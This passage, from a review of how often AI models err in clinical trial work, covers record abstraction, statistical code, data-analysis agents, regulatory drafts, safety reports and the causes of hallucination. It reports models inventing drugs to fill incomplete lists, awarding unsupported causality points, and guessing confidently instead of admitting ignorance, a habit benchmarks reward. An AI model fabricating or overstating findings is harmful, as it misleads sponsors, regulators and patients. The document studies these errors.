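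The models did worst on the reason for the visit (12% accuracy) and the time of arrival (20%). A patient's arrival time may differ between the ambulance handover, the triage note and the nurse's record, and the abstractor has to know which one the registry requires. Matheson and colleagues doubt that such questions have no right answer, because then the abstractors should have disagreed nearly as often as the models erred. Their argument is good but not conclusive, since they did not record human agreement for each type of question. The set had so many easy questions that the abstractors could have disagreed often on the few hardest ones and still reached 98% agreement overall.

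A model that gets the arrival time wrong for 20 of 25 patients is probably applying the wrong rule consistently. If so, a clearer instruction might fix much of the problem. Until someone notices the error, a trial that depends on the time from arrival to treatment could produce a biased result.

Flagging uncertain answers would not have helped much. The researchers told the models to decline when unsure, but they declined only 43 times and gave roughly 400 wrong answers. The abstractors had also chosen which documents the models should read for each type of question, an advantage the models would lack in autonomous use. The study doesn't give a fabrication rate, since a "mismatch" can be an invented value or a real one from the wrong note.

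Human abstractors are sometimes less consistent than these two. *Using natural language processing to extract information from clinical text*, a review of older methods, reports that human abstraction is 72% to 95% accurate, depending on the task. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, a model cut abstraction time by more than 90% and found an outcome the human reviewers missed. The gap between people and models may well be smaller on narrower tasks than in the heart registry.

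### Statistics and analysis code

Language models have become reliable at simple statistics. *Can large language models accurately compute descriptive statistics from structured datasets?* compared ChatGPT and Claude with the statistical program Stata on 624 items, such as means and standard deviations. The models' answers matched Stata's exactly on 92.3% of items. The other 48 items were all quartiles, which have several valid definitions. For the eight readings 120, 124, 128, 132, 136, 140, 144 and 148, the lower quartile is 126 under one common definition and 127 under another. After allowing for these differences, the researchers found no calculation errors.

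Writing code for an analysis is harder. Seboe and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating the performance of ChatGPT‑5, Claude, and DeepSeek for statistical analysis*, adapted 32 examples from a public Stata tutorial. All three models chose the right test every time. Between 87.5% and 96.9% of their commands were correct or differed from the reference only in ways unlikely to matter. The rest, up to four of the 32 in any one round, were conceptual mistakes that could have changed the conclusion. The tutorial may well have been in the models' training data, and data from a real trial are much messier.

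*Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports a wider range of accuracy for AI-written statistical code, from 32% to 93%, depending on the task and how specific the instructions are. Errors in complex analyses included wrong degrees of freedom (a number that affects how strong the evidence appears) and implausible confidence intervals. These figures come from earlier studies and may be out of date.

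#### Agents that explore data

Data-analysis agents write their own code, run it and decide what to look at next. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DDR-Bench, which tests these agents without giving them a question to answer. An agent receives a database and the name of a patient, company or study participant, and explores until it decides to write its report. Of the three databases, one contains American hospital records, one contains wearable-sensor data and one contains company accounts, so none comes from a clinical trial.

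The researchers hid the doctors' notes and other text that went with the data, and used this text to make a checklist of facts that a good analyst could have worked out. Accuracy is the share of those facts that the agent's findings supported, as judged by GPT-5 mini. To measure the hallucination rate, people checked 1,850 findings for true facts that the agent could not have obtained from the data it had seen.

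| Model | Accuracy, all databases | Hallucination rate, hospital records | Hallucination rate, average of the three databases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 47.7% | 6.15% | 4.08% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 0% | 1.77% |
| GLM-4.6 | 37.5% | 0% | 1.65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.1% | 2.86% | 0.95% |
| Kimi K2 | 36.4% | 0% | 3.76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34.6% | 2.38% | 1.10% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 32.3% | 9.09% | 5.59% |
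| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.7% | 0% | 0.61% |
| Qwen3-Next | 30.6% | 5.26% | 5.69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 0% | 0.85% |

The hallucination rates look low, but they don't show how often an agent reports something false, because they leave out an important group of errors. When querying the hospital records, some agents retrieved only part of a medication list, then added drugs they guessed from the diagnosis. A guessed drug counted as a hallucination only if the patient had really taken it, so the rates exclude fabricated entries for drugs the patient never took. The researchers chose this definition to find out whether the models were relying on memorised data, and it suits that purpose.

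The samples were also small. If the researchers drew them evenly, there were about 60 findings for each model and database, and even a result of 0% would be compatible with a true rate of around 5%.

Omission was a much bigger problem. Even Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the most accurate model, found only about a third of the checklist facts in the hospital records. The researchers examined 206 failures by hand and attributed 58% to models exploring too little, such as by stopping too early or never opening the relevant table. In other cases, stronger models made assumptions that the data did not support, or mistook a falling trend for a rising one.

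A trial's main analysis is easier in one respect, because the protocol specifies the question. When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-Next explicit questions, its average accuracy rose from about 30% to 43%. On the hospital records, it rose from at most 21% to 27%. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do considerably better.

### Code that runs but answers the wrong question

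A program can run without an error message and still estimate the wrong thing. In the invented abstract from earlier, 18 of the 120 people on the drug and nine of the 120 on placebo left early. Suppose the protocol calls for an estimate of how much the drug lowers blood pressure in everyone assigned to it. Many statistical programs silently drop any participant with a missing value, so a simple comparison at week 12 would use only the 213 people who stayed.

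That comparison answers a different question, namely how the drug performed in people who kept taking it. Assume that those who stayed improved by 14 mmHg on the drug and 6 mmHg on placebo, while those who left did not improve at all. The program reports a benefit of 8 mmHg, but the benefit across everyone assigned is a little over 6 mmHg. Both numbers are arithmetically correct. (Statisticians would handle the missing readings more carefully than by assuming no improvement, but they have to decide how before they see the results.)

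A language model can make this mistake if it is told only to "compare blood pressure at week 12". It can also analyse the reading taken on arrival instead of the one taken after rest, or count adverse events when the protocol asks for the number of people who had one. Tests that use textbook examples will miss most of these errors, because the question and the right variables are already clear.

#### What double programming and automated checks catch

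In independent double programming, a second programmer works from the same written plan without seeing the first one's code, and the team investigates any difference in the results. This catches mistakes that two people are unlikely to share, such as a reversed sign or a lost group of records. If each programmer gets 5% of the results wrong, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.25% of the results, and the comparison will miss only the cases where their wrong numbers match.

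Comparing two programs works much less well when they share a cause of error. If the plan doesn't say what to do about participants who left early, both programmers may let the software drop them, and their results will agree. Using one model to write both programs makes shared mistakes more likely, a weakness the EviSearch agents also had. Using a different model for the second program might help, but a person who knows the trial is more likely to notice that the plan is unclear.

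None of the coding tests described here used double programming to check AI-written programs for a real trial, so they don't show what share of the errors double programming would catch, or how many more it would miss if AI wrote both versions.

Automated checks are good at catching errors that break a fixed rule. The evaluation of *ProCARE* (2026), an agent for studies based on routine patient data, counts a "schema hallucination" as an outright failure. The term usually means that the code refers to a table or column that the database doesn't have, which is easy to detect because the query will normally fail. A query that uses an existing but wrong column will run, so the check has to be more specific. In the blood-pressure example, a rule that the main analysis must include all 240 participants would stop the program that used 213.

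Another approach is to keep the model from doing any calculations. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes an agent for bioequivalence studies, which test whether two versions of a drug, such as a generic and the original, produce similar levels in the blood. A language model chooses the next command from written decision tables, and fixed Python and R programs compute every number. The developers checked those programs against two datasets published by the European Medicines Agency and against separate calculations in R. Every permitted path ends either in a decision the programs computed or in a referral to a person.

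The agent also handles missing data by a rule fixed in advance and logs each omitted record with the reason, so a reviewer can see who was left out and why. Silently dropping 27 participants would have hidden this. But bioequivalence studies are unusually standardised, so their decision tables can cover most of the choices an analyst will face. Such tables would be much harder to write for a large trial with many outcomes, where more of the analysis depends on the details of the protocol.

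## How often does AI err in regulatory documents and safety reports?

A medical writer starts a clinical study report with many tables already produced by statistical programs. The writer turns the important ones into text, then shortens that text for the submission's summaries and for the public. (European law requires sponsors to make trial results available in lay language, as *Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research* notes.) Each version contains less of the original data than the one before, so errors become harder to spot.

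### From tables to text

*Using large language models for safety-related table summarization in clinical study reports* (Landman, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition Pfizer ran in 2023. Six technology companies practised on about 50 finished reports, then had 24 hours to write the safety sections of 22 others, mostly using GPT-3.5. In most teams' systems, software pulled the figures out of the tables, filters and simple arithmetic selected what to mention, and the model wrote it up. The teams differed most in factual accuracy. Some let a person correct the extracted tables before the model wrote anything, which made the extracted data much more accurate.

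So some errors enter before any writing starts. In the invented blood-pressure trial, two people on the drug fainted and nobody on placebo did. If the software misreads a column, both fainting cases will appear in the draft under placebo.

Other errors come from the writing. A model may add that the drug was "well tolerated", a stock phrase in such reports, although 15% of the drug group left early and nobody recorded why. Caveats tend to disappear when text gets shorter. For example, a summary might give an 8 mmHg benefit but leave out the full report's caveat that it applies only to the 213 people who stayed in the trial. Documents can also contradict each other, for instance if the report uses the final count of adverse events and the summary still has last month's.

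Contradictions of this kind occurred before AI. Lu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, cite corrections to papers for the FDA's cancer advisory committees, where the usual checks had missed arithmetic errors and wrong denominators. Their system, PROVE, uses GPT-5.2 only to interpret the row and column labels, and ordinary programs do the checking. They planted 15 errors in each of ten simulated sets of trial tables and reworded some of the labels. PROVE found 149 of the 150 errors, while the same programs found only 53% when they had to match labels exactly. Biostatisticians who reviewed seven of the sets, for 15 minutes to an hour each, also found fewer errors than PROVE.

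The programs could check every type of error that was planted, so the 99.3% doesn't apply to errors for which nobody has written a rule. PROVE would catch a summary that gave the wrong number of fainting episodes, but probably not one that claimed without justification that a treatment was "well tolerated".

### Drafts for regulators

*Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) is the Takeda and Weave Bio study that reported a 97% time saving. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the laboratory and animal studies for two applications to begin human testing, and one experienced regulatory writer scored the drafts against a checklist. Correctness was above 89% of the maximum in every section. For the two toxicology summaries, however, completeness was 32% and 59%, and emphasis (whether the draft highlighted the critical findings) was 7% and 37%.

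These percentages are shares of the available marks, so a score of 89% doesn't mean that 11% of the statements were false. One draft gave the onset of an effect as 11 hours when it was 7, and another reported an increase where the study had found a decrease. The model also wrote that effects grew with the dose when they did not.

Eser and colleagues report no critical regulatory errors, but the drafts contained mistakes that seem to fit their own definition of one. Their two examples of a critical error are attributing the wrong "no observed adverse effect level" (the highest dose at which animals show no harm, and a common starting point for choosing the first human dose) and omitting a mandatory analysis of the doses that the animals received. The drafts omitted that analysis every time, and they assigned no-adverse-effect levels to test-tube experiments, where the concept doesn't apply.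 The assessor may have judged that neither mistake would mislead a regulator in these cases, but a sponsor shouldn't read the result as a critical error rate of zero. All the authors worked for the vendor or the sponsor.

### Summaries for doctors, patients and insurers

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,800 AI-written trial summaries, but its main finding is based on 51 of them. The benchmark covers 200 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, 146 of them in cancer and the rest in mental health and type 2 diabetes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote a separate summary of every trial for healthcare providers, patients, and the payers who decide which drugs to cover. Williams prompted the models to use only the registry record and to acknowledge missing data.

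A small language model scored all 1,800 summaries by estimating whether the record supported each sentence. One person also graded 51 of them on six qualities, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The lowest average was 1.55, for unsupported claims. Factual accuracy, which covers the numbers, averaged 2.29, and the handling of statistical claims averaged 2.73.

The average grade of 1.55 limits what the error rate can have been. For 51 whole-number grades to average 1.55, between 23 and 37 of them must have been 1s. Between 45% and 73% of the graded summaries therefore had a clear violation, and at least 73% had some unsupported content. The rate per sentence would be lower, since each summary was 150–200 words long.

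Some of these claims may have been true. A summary that explains how a drug works breaks the rule if the registry record doesn't include that information, as in the earlier lisinopril example. The explanation might help a patient, but it would be a problem in a submission because reviewers expect to trace each statement to a source.

The automatic scores had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the human grades for unsupported claims, the benchmark's main problem, so scoring the other 1,749 summaries added no information about that problem. Williams also found that giving the models related papers raised the automatic scores by about 0.01. The gain was statistically significant, but given that lack of correlation, it doesn't show that the models made fewer unsupported claims.

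Error rates are lower for basic facts from short sources. Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, evaluated a newsletter that uses OpenAI models to summarise trial abstracts for hospital doctors. Of 96 summaries from the GPT-3.5 era, four contained information that was not in the abstract, and 14.6% gave the sample size wrongly or not at all. A reviewer also checked seven fields in 30 summaries from September and October 2025. Two had the wrong comparison group, one the wrong sample size and one the wrong primary outcome. The other four fields had no errors, but with only 30 summaries, the true error rate in each could plausibly be as high as about 12%. None of the seven fields covered side effects or how strongly the conclusion was worded.

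*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, mostly from 2024, on summarising abstracts about prostate cancer. A panel of five language models classified 9.6% of the facts in these summaries as unsupported by the abstracts. The same panel rejected 40.6% of the facts in plain-language summaries written by people.

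That comparison is unfair to the human writers. Their summaries came from a different collection and probably included background for lay readers. The panel also checked these summaries only against titles and abstracts, so anything a writer had taken from the body of the paper counted as unsupported.

Making AI text more like human text does not necessarily make it safer. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* tested texts for individual cancer patients, and experts found critical errors in 5 of 25. When a second prompt steered the models towards an established style, automatic measures of wording and readability improved, but the number of texts with critical errors doubled to 10. In Pfizer's competition, a small model that one team retrained on finished reports also got better automatic scores but hallucinated.

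### Safety reports

Suppose a participant in the blood-pressure trial faints, breaks a wrist and goes to hospital. The safety team has to extract the adverse events from the site's report, code them in MedDRA (a dictionary of medical terms), and judge whether the drug caused them. Each step depends on the one before. If a model extracts the broken wrist but misses the fainting, the causality judgement can be useless even if the coding is perfect, because without the fainting, a broken wrist has no obvious link to a blood-pressure drug.

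*Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (2026) reports 95.1% accuracy for a language model that extracted adverse events from product labels. Its most common error was missing an event. Accuracy is probably lower on case reports, because a label is an orderly document edited by a company, while a case report may be a nurse's hurried account or a patient's letter.

Coding is harder to score because people often disagree about the right code. The Norwegian safety officers mentioned earlier matched the reference standard only 36% of the time on deliberately ambiguous descriptions. An AI system that also scored 36% on those descriptions would do as well as the officers, but it might fail on easy cases that they would get right.

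#### Missed events and invented events

*The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024) examines AI translation of Japanese safety reports into English. It separately counts the adverse events that the AI left out and those it invented, whereas an overall accuracy figure would give both errors equal weight.

The difference between missing an event and inventing one is largest for serious events, such as deaths and hospitalizations. American rules generally give a sponsor 15 days to report a serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, and seven if it was fatal or life-threatening. If a model misses the event, nobody knows that a report is due, and other participants keep taking the drug. An invented event usually prompts someone to call the site, where staff will explain that it never happened.

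In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reports, 20 describe a serious event. System A misses one of these and invents 40, while system B misses five and invents none. System A makes 41 errors and system B makes five, but most safety teams should prefer A because finding four more serious events matters more than avoiding 40 needless phone calls.

This holds only if someone makes the calls. Without human review, system A would record 59 serious events when there were only 20. The sponsor might stop a good drug, or overlook a real pattern among the false cases. As with patient matching, the best settings depend on whether a person confirms the result.

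#### Did the drug cause it?

Safety teams often use the Naranjo scale, a list of ten questions, to judge whether a drug caused an adverse event. Each answer can add or subtract points, depending, for example, on whether the event came after the drug and whether something else could explain it. A total of 0 or less means a causal link is doubtful, 1–4 possible, 5–8 probable, and 9 or more definite.

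Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, compared GPT-5.2 with experts at judging how likely it was that a drug caused the adverse event in reports from the FDA's public database. In a subset of 100 cases, the model chose the same category as the experts 45 times. The published percentages imply that the experts rated 65 of these cases "possible" and 35 "doubtful", so always answering "possible" would have matched the experts 65 times. GPT-5.2 rated 31 cases "probable", a higher rating than the experts gave any case.

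One cause was missing treatment dates. The reports hardly ever recorded them, so the experts gave no points for timing in 99% of cases. GPT-5.2 frequently awarded two points anyway, as if the timing fitted. This hallucination always biases the score towards blaming the drug.

Heckmann and colleagues raised the agreement to 72% by adjusting the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. But they chose the temperature separately for each case, based on how closely the answers matched the experts'. This method can't be used on a new report until experts have judged it. Changing the temperature for all cases at once made no difference.

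A newer system came closer to the experts' assessments, with human help. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) describes four agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, that searched the literature, checked the drug's label and assessed the case. A junior assessor then read the agents' evidence and assigned the scores. The table shows the results for 1,562 drug-event pairs.

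| Experts' category | MARCA: doubtful | MARCA: possible | MARCA: probable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubtful (867 pairs) | 765 | 100 | 2 |
| Possible (685 pairs) | 195 | 470 | 20 |
| Probable (10 pairs) | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The two agreed on 79.4% of pairs. This is a generous estimate of what the agents could do alone, because a person did the scoring, apparently the same junior assessor who had drafted the expert answers. The 1,562 pairs came from only 215 reports, and one report supplied 371 of the pairs.

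The 195 pairs that dropped from possible to doubtful are the most worrying. They make up 28% of the pairs for which the experts thought the drug might be responsible, and a team that sets doubtful cases aside would stop looking at them. MARCA's main bias was the opposite of GPT-5.2's, so a sponsor can't assume that every system will err on the side of caution.

Experts also disagree with each other, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. Heckmann and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which five senior specialists judged 31 drug-event pairs and agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.05). Trial records usually include the dates that these public reports lacked, so GPT-5.2's timing error should be less common in trials, though neither study tested this.

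### Elsa and the FDA's own use of AI

In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, a language model that helps staff with tasks such as writing and summarising reports. In July, CNN reported that FDA employees said Elsa had made up studies and misrepresented real research. The commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, replied that he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff did not have to use the tool. Jeremy Walsh, the agency's head of AI, acknowledged that Elsa could hallucinate, like other language models.

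These accounts show that the problem occurred, but not how often. Misrepresented research is harder to catch than an invented study, as with the citations discussed earlier. Making the tool optional doesn't protect reviewers who choose to use it.

In December 2025, the agency announced plans to expand its use of agents to support premarket reviews, inspections and administrative work, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* By July 2026, both Makary and Walsh had left. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, a regulatory strategist, told Bilodeau it was unclear who was now in charge of agency-wide efforts. Clear leadership matters for agents in particular, because someone has to decide what they may do without a reviewer's approval.

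### When AI writes the submission and helps review it

A sponsor can now use a model to draft a summary, and an FDA reviewer may then read only Elsa's shortened version of it. A caveat can be lost at either step. If each model keeps a caveat 80% of the time, independently of the other, the caveat reaches the reviewer 64% of the time.

As with double programming, a second check catches fewer errors if the sponsor's and agency's models have similar weaknesses. Suppose a draft contains 100 errors and the sponsor's AI checker catches 80. If the agency's tool also catches 80% of errors, and its misses are unrelated to the sponsor's, it will miss only four of the remaining 20. If both tools miss the same kinds of error, all 20 could remain, even though both checks will look clean to the reviewer.

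A sponsor's choice of emphasis can also mislead an AI reviewer. Windisch (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, asked OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, whether 250 cancer trials had met their primary endpoint. The model wrongly judged ten failed trials successful when it saw only the conclusions, but judged them correctly from the title and full abstract. Six of the ten conclusions did not mention the primary endpoint. People wrote those abstracts, but an AI-drafted summary with the same omission would presumably mislead a model too.

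Reviewers, or their tools, can best guard against errors by working from the underlying data as well as the sponsor's text. FDA statisticians usually receive individual participants' data and can rerun the main analysis, so they have a good chance of catching a wrong primary result. They are less likely to notice that a summary leaves out two people who fainted, unless someone compares it with the safety tables.

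## Why do models invent facts, and how far can the rate be lowered?

Language models invent facts mainly because some facts are too rare for them to learn and because training rewards a plausible guess more than an admission of ignorance. In paired tests, giving a model the right reference material has cut hallucinations by three-quarters or more. No remedy has reliably eliminated them, and the remaining errors tend to be hard to spot.

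### Facts too rare to learn

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the main account of the causes, treating the two stages of training separately. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text, producing what is called a base model. Some of what it learns, such as spelling, follows patterns, but other facts are arbitrary. A person's name does not help to predict their birthday, so a model that has not seen the date often enough can only produce a plausible one. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

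How often a base model invents facts depends on how many facts its training text mentions only once. This follows from an estimate by Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, about a fifth of future sightings will be of species not yet on the list. Similarly, the share of facts that appear once in the training text is an estimate of the share the model has never seen. A base model writes about unfamiliar people roughly as often as its training text would, and 364 of the 365 possible birthdays for each person are wrong. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

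Much of the trial literature is like this. For example, the number of people who fainted in a small trial may appear in only one paper. The explanation also fits the citation test described earlier, in which models fabricated fewer references on topics with large, famous trials.

The birthday result is a special case of a theorem that compares writing with checking. Imagine a set of statements, half of them true and half false ones picked at random, and count a statement as "valid" if the base model gives it a high enough probability. Then:

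error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when classifying) − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid statements and E the set of erroneous ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny when erroneous statements far outnumber valid ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. If a model misclassifies 10% of the statements and the other two terms are negligible, at least 20% of what it writes will be wrong.

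This does not prove that every AI system must hallucinate. The bound guarantees errors only when δ is small, as it usually is after pretraining. A system that declines whenever it is unsure no longer matches the frequencies in the text, so δ is large and the bound can fall to zero. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it couldn't draft a protocol. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) presents an earlier version of the theorem that did not allow for "I don't know" answers. People who cite the title as proof that hallucination is unavoidable tend to overlook that the result applies only to calibrated models.

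Rare facts can't explain every error in trial work, because the text given to the model often contains the answer. For example, a model might enter the blood pressure taken on arrival instead of the one taken after rest, even though the note includes both. Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to a poor model. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts, while the same company's reasoning model, R1, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Models also repeat mistakes from their training text.

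### Guessing as a trained habit

In the second stage, post-training, developers try to make the model useful and truthful and measure progress with benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 on average if it guesses and 0 if it declines. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit at best.

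The paper proposes telling the model how confident it must be to answer. If the threshold is *t*, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and declining scores zero. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is exactly 90% sure expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 from answering, the same as from declining. This proposal rests on an argument about incentives, and the paper does not measure how much less models would guess if benchmarks changed.

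Recent test results suggest that training can change how often models guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions for the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals, so it measures how often a model guesses when it does not know. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, with only a modest gain in accuracy.

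Strong models can still guess often. Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), answering 79% of questions correctly at maximum effort. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, is 67, which implies that it answered about 12% wrongly and refused or partly answered about 9%. It therefore guessed wrongly on more than half of the questions it did not get right. That rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at some settings.

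None of these are clinical error rates, partly because they leave out all the correct answers. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest has a "hallucination rate" of 50%, but only 2.5% of its responses are wrong. The questions also test memory, whereas a model extracting a blood pressure can read it in the note. Health is only one of six subject areas, and version 1.1 dropped the questions that had become too easy. A low rate also doesn't show that a model is capable. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that probably declines to answer most questions.

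### Medical training and step-by-step reasoning

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) found that medical models hallucinated more than general ones, even though training on medical text should help if gaps in knowledge cause hallucinations. It compared seven general models with four medical ones on seven tasks from an existing benchmark. Three tasks test reasoning, such as noticing that none of the offered answers is right or that a question is nonsense. The other four test memory of published papers, for example by asking for a paper's title from its PubMed number.

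The median share of hallucination-free responses was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. The paper's test statistic implies that the general model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings of a general model with a medical one. MedGemma, one of the medical models, ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%.

The medical models differed in other ways too, so this doesn't show that medical training does harm. Two that the paper describes have 13 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading general models. Other comparisons are mixed, so a sponsor can't safely assume that a medical model is more reliable. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) tested 15 models with deliberately difficult medical questions, and the medical ones hallucinated slightly less (64% against 67%). In a study covered by heise online's *Medical False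 Statements*, the general model GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of false medical statements, and some medical models did much worse.

Asking the models to reason step by step helped more consistently, significantly reducing hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. The error rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, fell from 12.4% to less than 3%. Newer models tend to reason this way by default, so the instruction probably helps less now. Reasoning can also add errors, because a model that starts from a false premise may build on it. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* reports more logic errors for this reason, even though the answers were better organised.

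Physicians who examined the remaining hallucinations attributed 64–72% of them to failures of causal or temporal reasoning, and the rest to gaps in knowledge. In one example, GPT-4o put findings from a clinic visit and an emergency department at the wrong points in a patient's timeline. The same mistake in a trial could place a side effect before the first dose. The percentages are rough because seven annotators agreed only moderately on how to classify the hallucinations (an index of 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement). If they are roughly right, more documents alone won't fix most of these errors, because the facts were already available.

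The paper also includes a late-2024 survey of 70 clinicians and researchers, in which 91.8% said they had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought hallucinations could harm patients. These percentages do not measure how often hallucinations occur.

### Supplying the source

The most direct remedy for missing knowledge is to put the relevant document in the prompt. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 213 prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital. Qwen3-14B, a small open model running on the hospital's own server, checked each prescription twice, first using only what it had learned in training and then with excerpts from the package insert, the official leaflet on a drug's doses, uses and interactions. Ordinary software looked up each drug by its code and added the matching excerpts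 to the prompt. Senior pharmacists counted any assertion that contradicted the insert or clinical guidance as a hallucination.

The number of affected prescriptions fell from 42 (19.7%) to 10 (4.7%). With a sample this small, the true rate with inserts could be between about 3% and 8%.

The inserts cut wrong doses and false indications from 26 to 2, but errors about drug interactions only from 16 to 8. A dose is usually stated in one insert, while the model may have to combine two or more to identify an interaction. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model still goes beyond the text when the inserts of several drugs overlap.

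The design may slightly overstate the benefit of adding the inserts, because the pharmacists judged the answers mainly against those same inserts. They also judged only the problems that the model reported, so false statements in its reasons for approving a prescription were not counted.

Giving a model reference material can reduce hallucinations without making its work more accurate. In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 assign German procedure codes to 100 reports of brain tumour operations, and repeated the test with different reference material.

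| Material given to GPT-5 | Reports coded correctly | Total hallucinations | Reports with a hallucination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44 | 105 | 37 |
| Official code catalogue (662 pages) | 44 | 51 | 38 |
| Coding rules for these operations | 79 | 8 | 8 |
| Example phrases with their codes | 70 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 86 | 6 | 6 |

The catalogue halved the total, but just as many reports contained a hallucination and no more were correct. It seems mainly to have prevented complete failures. Without it, GPT-5 gave nine reports a set of codes with no plausible relation to the operation. The big improvement came from rules that stated when each common code applies. For the blood-pressure example, this suggests that a line such as "use the reading taken after five minutes' rest" would help more than attaching the whole protocol.

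The rules covered one type of operation at one hospital, so writing them for a whole trial would take much more work. The paper's counts also conflict in places. For each of the first two rows, it lists 44 correct and 66 wrong reports out of 100.

### Quotations and fixed rules

A sponsor can also require the model to quote the passage behind each claim. A simple program can then catch invented passages by searching the source for the quoted words, but this search doesn't check whether a genuine passage supports the claim. If a model enters 158 and quotes "158/94 on arrival", the quotation is genuine but the value is still wrong. Requiring quotations also doesn't prevent or reveal omissions.

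In the Shanghai study, every alert came with a link to the relevant part of the insert. The system raised alerts on 77 prescriptions. Fifteen were false alarms, and the pharmacists accepted five of those. Liu and colleagues did not test alerts without links, so it isn't clear how much the links helped.

Fixed rules are better at catching impossible values. Lehmann and colleagues distinguished codes that don't exist from real codes attached to the wrong procedure. Their averages imply that 94 of the 172 hallucinations in the table were nonexistent codes. Checking every code against the catalogue would catch all 94 but none of the other 78. The overall rate would look much better, but the remaining errors are the ones a reviewer is most likely to miss.

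A rule can still be worth having if it doesn't remove correct output. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) describes a phone-based system in which a small rule-based check kept false outputs from the user without losing any correctly read medicines. A later version, with a larger model and a line-by-line check of numbers, produced no unsafe output, though it found only 67% of the medicines, up from 8%. The test used just 15 synthetic documents, with all the handwriting by one person, and finding no unsafe output in 15 documents is compatible with a true rate of around 20%.

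### Why a second model catches less than expected

Another option is to have a second model check the first. A theorem by Kalai and colleagues gives this some support, because it treats checking a statement as easier than writing a correct one. But the theorem's false statements are random, while a second model has to judge the first model's most plausible mistakes.

Vendors sometimes multiply error rates. If each model is wrong 1% of the time, the argument goes, both will be wrong only once in 10,000. This is true only if their errors are independent. In general:

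P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The Shanghai study gives an idea of how large ρ can be, because it ran the same prescriptions with and without the inserts. Ten prescriptions had hallucinations with the inserts, and nine of those also had them without. If the errors were independent, the overlap would have been about two. The correlation is about 0.39. At that level, two systems with 1% error rates would both be wrong about 40 times in 10,000.

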